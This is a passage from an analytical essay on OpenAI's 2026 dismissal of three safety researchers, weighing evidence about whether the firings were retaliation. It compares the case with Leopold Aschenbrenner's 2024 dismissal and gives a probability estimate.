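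The three didn't mention Signal or the phone checks in their letter. The newspaper said the checks had taken place the month before. The three may have left these out on legal advice. Many people leave disappearing messages on for all their chats, so the setting is only mild evidence that the three had something to hide. Unfortunately, it also deletes the texts that could have cleared them.

They mentioned a rumour that they had shared a memo meant for the board. They said nobody at OpenAI had ever raised this with them, and OpenAI has not publicly accused them of it, so outsiders should give the rumour no weight.

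### A real breach can still be a pretext

OpenAI and Balesni could both be partly right about the motive. Suppose 50 employees discuss their work with outside friends in ways that technically break company policy. Managers know about most of them but dismiss only the three who campaigned against a new model design. OpenAI could then truthfully say that it dismissed the three for breaking its rules, and Balesni that they would still have their jobs if they had kept quiet about safety.

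Selective punishment is easy to confuse with selective investigation, though. A company that searches three phones will find breaches only on those three, even if 20 others contain worse. OpenAI had a reason to search these phones other than dislike of their owners' views, because it was looking for a leaker and the owners knew and cared about the subject of the leak. A fair comparison would be with other employees whose breaches OpenAI also discovered.

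Balesni said OpenAI had fired them for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". He can't know this directly, because he wasn't there when the managers decided. The motive could also lie between his account and the company's. Managers may have had no objection to the safety work itself but been angry that staff were discussing a valuable design with people at other companies.

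### What each side risked by speaking

Unlike Kokotajlo, who chose to risk his equity, these three didn't choose to lose their jobs. OpenAI would also have fired an employee it caught selling secrets, so the dismissals don't show that the three are sincere. Only what they risked by publishing the letter can count as evidence of their sincerity.

They had a lot to gain by publishing. The press had already named them, and if they had stayed silent, the accusation would have come up in every job interview. Both guilty and innocent people would want to reply in that position, so their reply is hardly evidence either way.

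The details they chose to include are better evidence. Wang said that she had asked IT to remove her access, that IT failed to do so, and that she told the executive about the email within minutes. If any of this is false, OpenAI could easily show it. Balesni said in a letter addressed partly to a board committee that board members and top executives knew about his work. It would be foolish to invent that claim, because those readers could easily check it.

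Claims about motive are much safer to make, since OpenAI can't prove what its managers were thinking. Balesni's explanation for the dismissals is also the one most likely to appeal to the safety organisations that might hire him, so it deserves much less weight than Wang's account of the email.

OpenAI had strong reasons of its own to deny that it punishes safety staff. It was preparing to sell shares to the public and had recently received a subpoena from California's attorney general. Its statement carried some legal risk, because the three could sue if the company had falsely accused them of misconduct. But phrases such as "sensitive information" and "clear policies" are so broad that claims based on them would be difficult to prove false.

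The company's usual reasons for silence (trade secrets, a possible lawsuit and employees' privacy) all apply here. The privacy argument is weaker than it was on 1 October, because the names are now public and the three have described some of the accusations themselves. The three could remove that argument altogether by giving OpenAI written permission to publish what it found about them. Such an offer would be a much better signal than the letter, because only people confident about what the file contains would want to make it.

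### What METR and former colleagues have said

METR received Korbak's messages, so it knows more about that part of the dispute than any other outsider. It appears not to have commented publicly on the dismissals. Its silence isn't evidence against Korbak, because METR depends on labs for access and probably can't discuss private messages without OpenAI's agreement.

OpenAI's current staff also seem to have said very little under their own names, although Forlini describes continuing controversy inside the company. Wang thinks staff learned from the dismissals that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside groups "could be next". If she is right, colleagues who support the three would probably keep quiet, but colleagues who think the three broke the rules might also prefer not to say so about friends.

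The most useful comment came from Joshua Achiam, who had left OpenAI in July. According to 爱范儿, he didn't think safety researchers should have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets. But he thought it mattered greatly what kind of information the three had allegedly mishandled, and that OpenAI had said too little about it to justify such a drastic step. He had opposed such disclosures when he criticised the Right to Warn letter in 2024, so his doubts count for more than those of a habitual critic. However, his doubts were about OpenAI's explanation, and he didn't claim to know what had happened.

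Whether the three count as whistleblowers is a separate question. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, who knew of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety groups and thought there probably shouldn't be one. He withheld judgment on the dismissals until more was known. The three don't really claim to be whistleblowers. They say they were doing their jobs, and nobody has shown that the information concerned any wrongdoing.

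### The records that would settle it

| Disputed fact | Record that would decide it | Who holds it | How it could become public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Korbak tell METR more than he was allowed to? | His messages, and OpenAI's instructions to him | OpenAI, and METR for the messages | Both organisations agree to publish, or a court orders it |
| What did the three tell Greenblatt? | The Signal chats, if they survive | The people in the chats, and OpenAI if it made copies | Any of them releases the messages |
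| Did Wang ask IT to remove her access? | Her IT requests, the email access log and her message to the executive | OpenAI | OpenAI releases them without the executive's name |
| Was the policy clear? | The written policy as it stood that summer | OpenAI | OpenAI publishes it |
| Would anyone have lost their job for this? | What happened to other employees who broke the same rules | OpenAI | OpenAI publishes the numbers, or a lawsuit reveals them |

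Wang's claim would be the easiest to check. If her account is right, there should be one IT request from before she opened the email and another from just after. If the first exists, the central part of her story holds up. If it doesn't, outsiders should trust her less on everything else, and perhaps trust the other two less as well, since they signed the same letter.

OpenAI could also easily release the written policy, which shouldn't contain technical secrets. If the policy plainly required approval before staff discussed model designs with outsiders, "clear policies" would be a fair description. OpenAI would have much more to explain if the policy told staff to use their judgment.

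The three might obtain a few records. California employers generally have to give former staff a copy of their personnel file on request, though it may not contain much about the investigation. A lawsuit would give them access to more, unless their contracts require private arbitration, where the evidence might also stay private. California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in could reveal Korbak's messages with METR if the court considers them relevant.

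On 29 October, twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman to ask what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was a reason to dismiss them. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. Constantin reports that the letter contained 11 sets of questions and set a deadline of 13 November. The letter also asked Altman to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information, and to keep a pause on OpenAI's most capable models until there was independent oversight.

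The letter isn't independent support for the three. Its writers called them "apparent whistleblowers", and Casar had already taken their side by calling the dismissals outrageous in the first few days, before anyone outside knew what the three had shared. He was still right to ask what it was.

Members of Congress can't force a company to answer a letter, though a committee can issue a subpoena. In August, Casar had already led dozens of members in asking OpenAI and Anthropic about their security failures, and both companies replied. Casar called OpenAI's reply "insufficient" because the company had not released its logs (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). The October letter adds that the reply left out warnings that two employees had given executives months before the break-in.

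As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have publicly answered the October letter, and no one seems to have published the policy, the IT requests or the investigation's findings. The *Wall Street Journal*'s report about the phones was the last substantial new evidence, so outsiders know little more than they did in late October.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024

In April 2024, OpenAI had already dismissed two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner later gave his side in a long podcast interview, which Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* summarises.

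Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to keep out foreign spies, particularly China's. After a serious security incident, he sent it to the board, and human resources gave him a formal warning for doing so. When OpenAI later dismissed him, the main official reason was a brainstorming document he had shared with outside researchers about six months earlier, after removing the confidential parts. OpenAI objected to a line about planning for AGI in 2027 or 2028, and also said he had been unforthcoming when questioned. By his account, someone at the company told him he was being dismissed and not just warned because of the security memo.

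If that is accurate, it is a clear case of selective punishment, because the company would have admitted that the breach alone deserved only a warning. OpenAI disputed it in July 2024, when a spokesperson told the *New York Times* that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure. Korbak, Wang and Balesni have not reported any similar admission, so they have less evidence for their claim about motive than he had for his.

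He also gave up more by choice. OpenAI dismissed him shortly before he would have earned equity worth almost $1 million. It offered him the equity anyway if he signed its exit papers, but he refused, which is good evidence that he believed his account. The three people dismissed in 2026 have not described any comparable offer.

Even if the leak was a pretext, OpenAI may have dismissed Aschenbrenner for something other than his views on safety. The Decoder relayed a report that the dismissals followed an internal power struggle and that he was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had taken part in the attempt to remove Altman.

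The earlier case makes the accusation of retaliation in 2026 more plausible, but it also counts against the three in one respect. After April 2024, everyone at OpenAI had reason to know that they could be fired for sharing a document with outside researchers, even if they removed the sensitive parts first. That makes it harder to accept that the three had no idea what they were allowed to share. But OpenAI then invited METR in and made Korbak its technical contact, and most people would take that as a sign that more sharing was now allowed.

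The list of disputed dismissals at OpenAI comes from news coverage. Hardly anyone would write about a salesman dismissed for leaking a price list, so outsiders can't tell from the list whether the company treats safety staff more harshly than other employees. Adding the senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in early 2026 doesn't change this, though her case might look like part of the pattern. She had opposed the launch of AI erotica on ChatGPT, according to KFGO.

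### Putting numbers on it

An outsider should estimate how likely it is that OpenAI would have kept the three people it dismissed if they had done the same things but never campaigned about safety. They might have been kept even if they broke a rule.

NAVEX's 16% figure for internal retaliation complaints is a reasonable lower limit for the starting estimate, since employers judge those complaints themselves. An outsider might start at 25%, consider any starting estimate from 16% to 40% defensible, and adjust only for what is unusual about this case.

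Their specific claims, which OpenAI doesn't appear to have rebutted in public, should raise the estimate. The disappearing messages should lower it, because we would expect them more often if there was a breach serious enough to get any employee dismissed. The earlier disputes at OpenAI should raise it a little, or not at all if they only reflect what journalists cover. All these ratios are guesses.

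| Assumption | Low | Middle | High | Final estimate if only this one changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 16% | 25% | 40% | 24% to 53% |
| Ratio for the specific, unrebutted claims | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 28% to 45% |
| Ratio for the disappearing messages | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 28% to 42% |
| Ratio for the earlier disputes | 1 | 1.4 | 2 | 28% to 44% |

With the middle values, the starting odds are 1 to 3, and multiplying by 1.7, 0.7 and 1.4 gives odds of about 0.56 to 1, or a probability of 36%. The probability is 10% if every assumption takes its low value and 75% if every one takes its high value. The public evidence alone therefore doesn't justify certainty about OpenAI's motive in either direction.

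The starting probability matters most, and it has little to do with these three people. Two readers could agree about the letter, the phones and Aschenbrenner and still end up 29 points apart because one thinks companies often punish critics and the other doesn't.

One good record would change the estimate far more than any of this. Suppose OpenAI's files showed that several engineers with no interest in safety campaigns had discussed designs with outsiders and received only warnings. If such a record is ten times as probable when the punishment was selective as when it was even-handed, the probability that it was selective rises from 36% to 85%. If the files instead showed that OpenAI had dismissed those engineers too, and that record is ten times as probable when the punishment was even-handed, the probability falls to 5%.

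### From three dismissals to a whole company

Even a firm answer about the three wouldn't settle much about OpenAI's safety culture. The earlier outsider starts with a 30% probability that the culture is poor. If selective punishment of safety staff has the same likelihood ratio of three, knowing that OpenAI had done it would raise her probability to 56%. But the estimate above puts the chance that it did at only 36%. If an ordinary dismissal would leave her at 30%, she should end up at about 39% (0.36 × 56 + 0.64 × 30).

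Three months earlier, hundreds of OpenAI employees had signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter with the company's official support. Korbak and colleagues put the final number at 394. OpenAI's staff could therefore evidently say in public that AI might be moving too fast. If OpenAI was punishing something other than a breach of its rules, that was more likely to be close contact with outsiders than worry about AI.

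That matters to outsiders, who depend on such contact. Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss the three, colleagues who don't know exactly what they did wrong will probably be more careful about whom they talk to. Silence from OpenAI's safety staff since October 2026 is therefore weaker evidence that they are satisfied. The company could undo some of the damage by publishing clear rules on working with outside groups, as the three asked.

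A few managers decided to dismiss three people after a leak that had alarmed them. They could have handled this fairly or badly whether or not OpenAI tests its models thoroughly. Outsiders therefore can't learn from the dispute whether OpenAI finishes its tests before a launch or gives its safety teams enough computing power.
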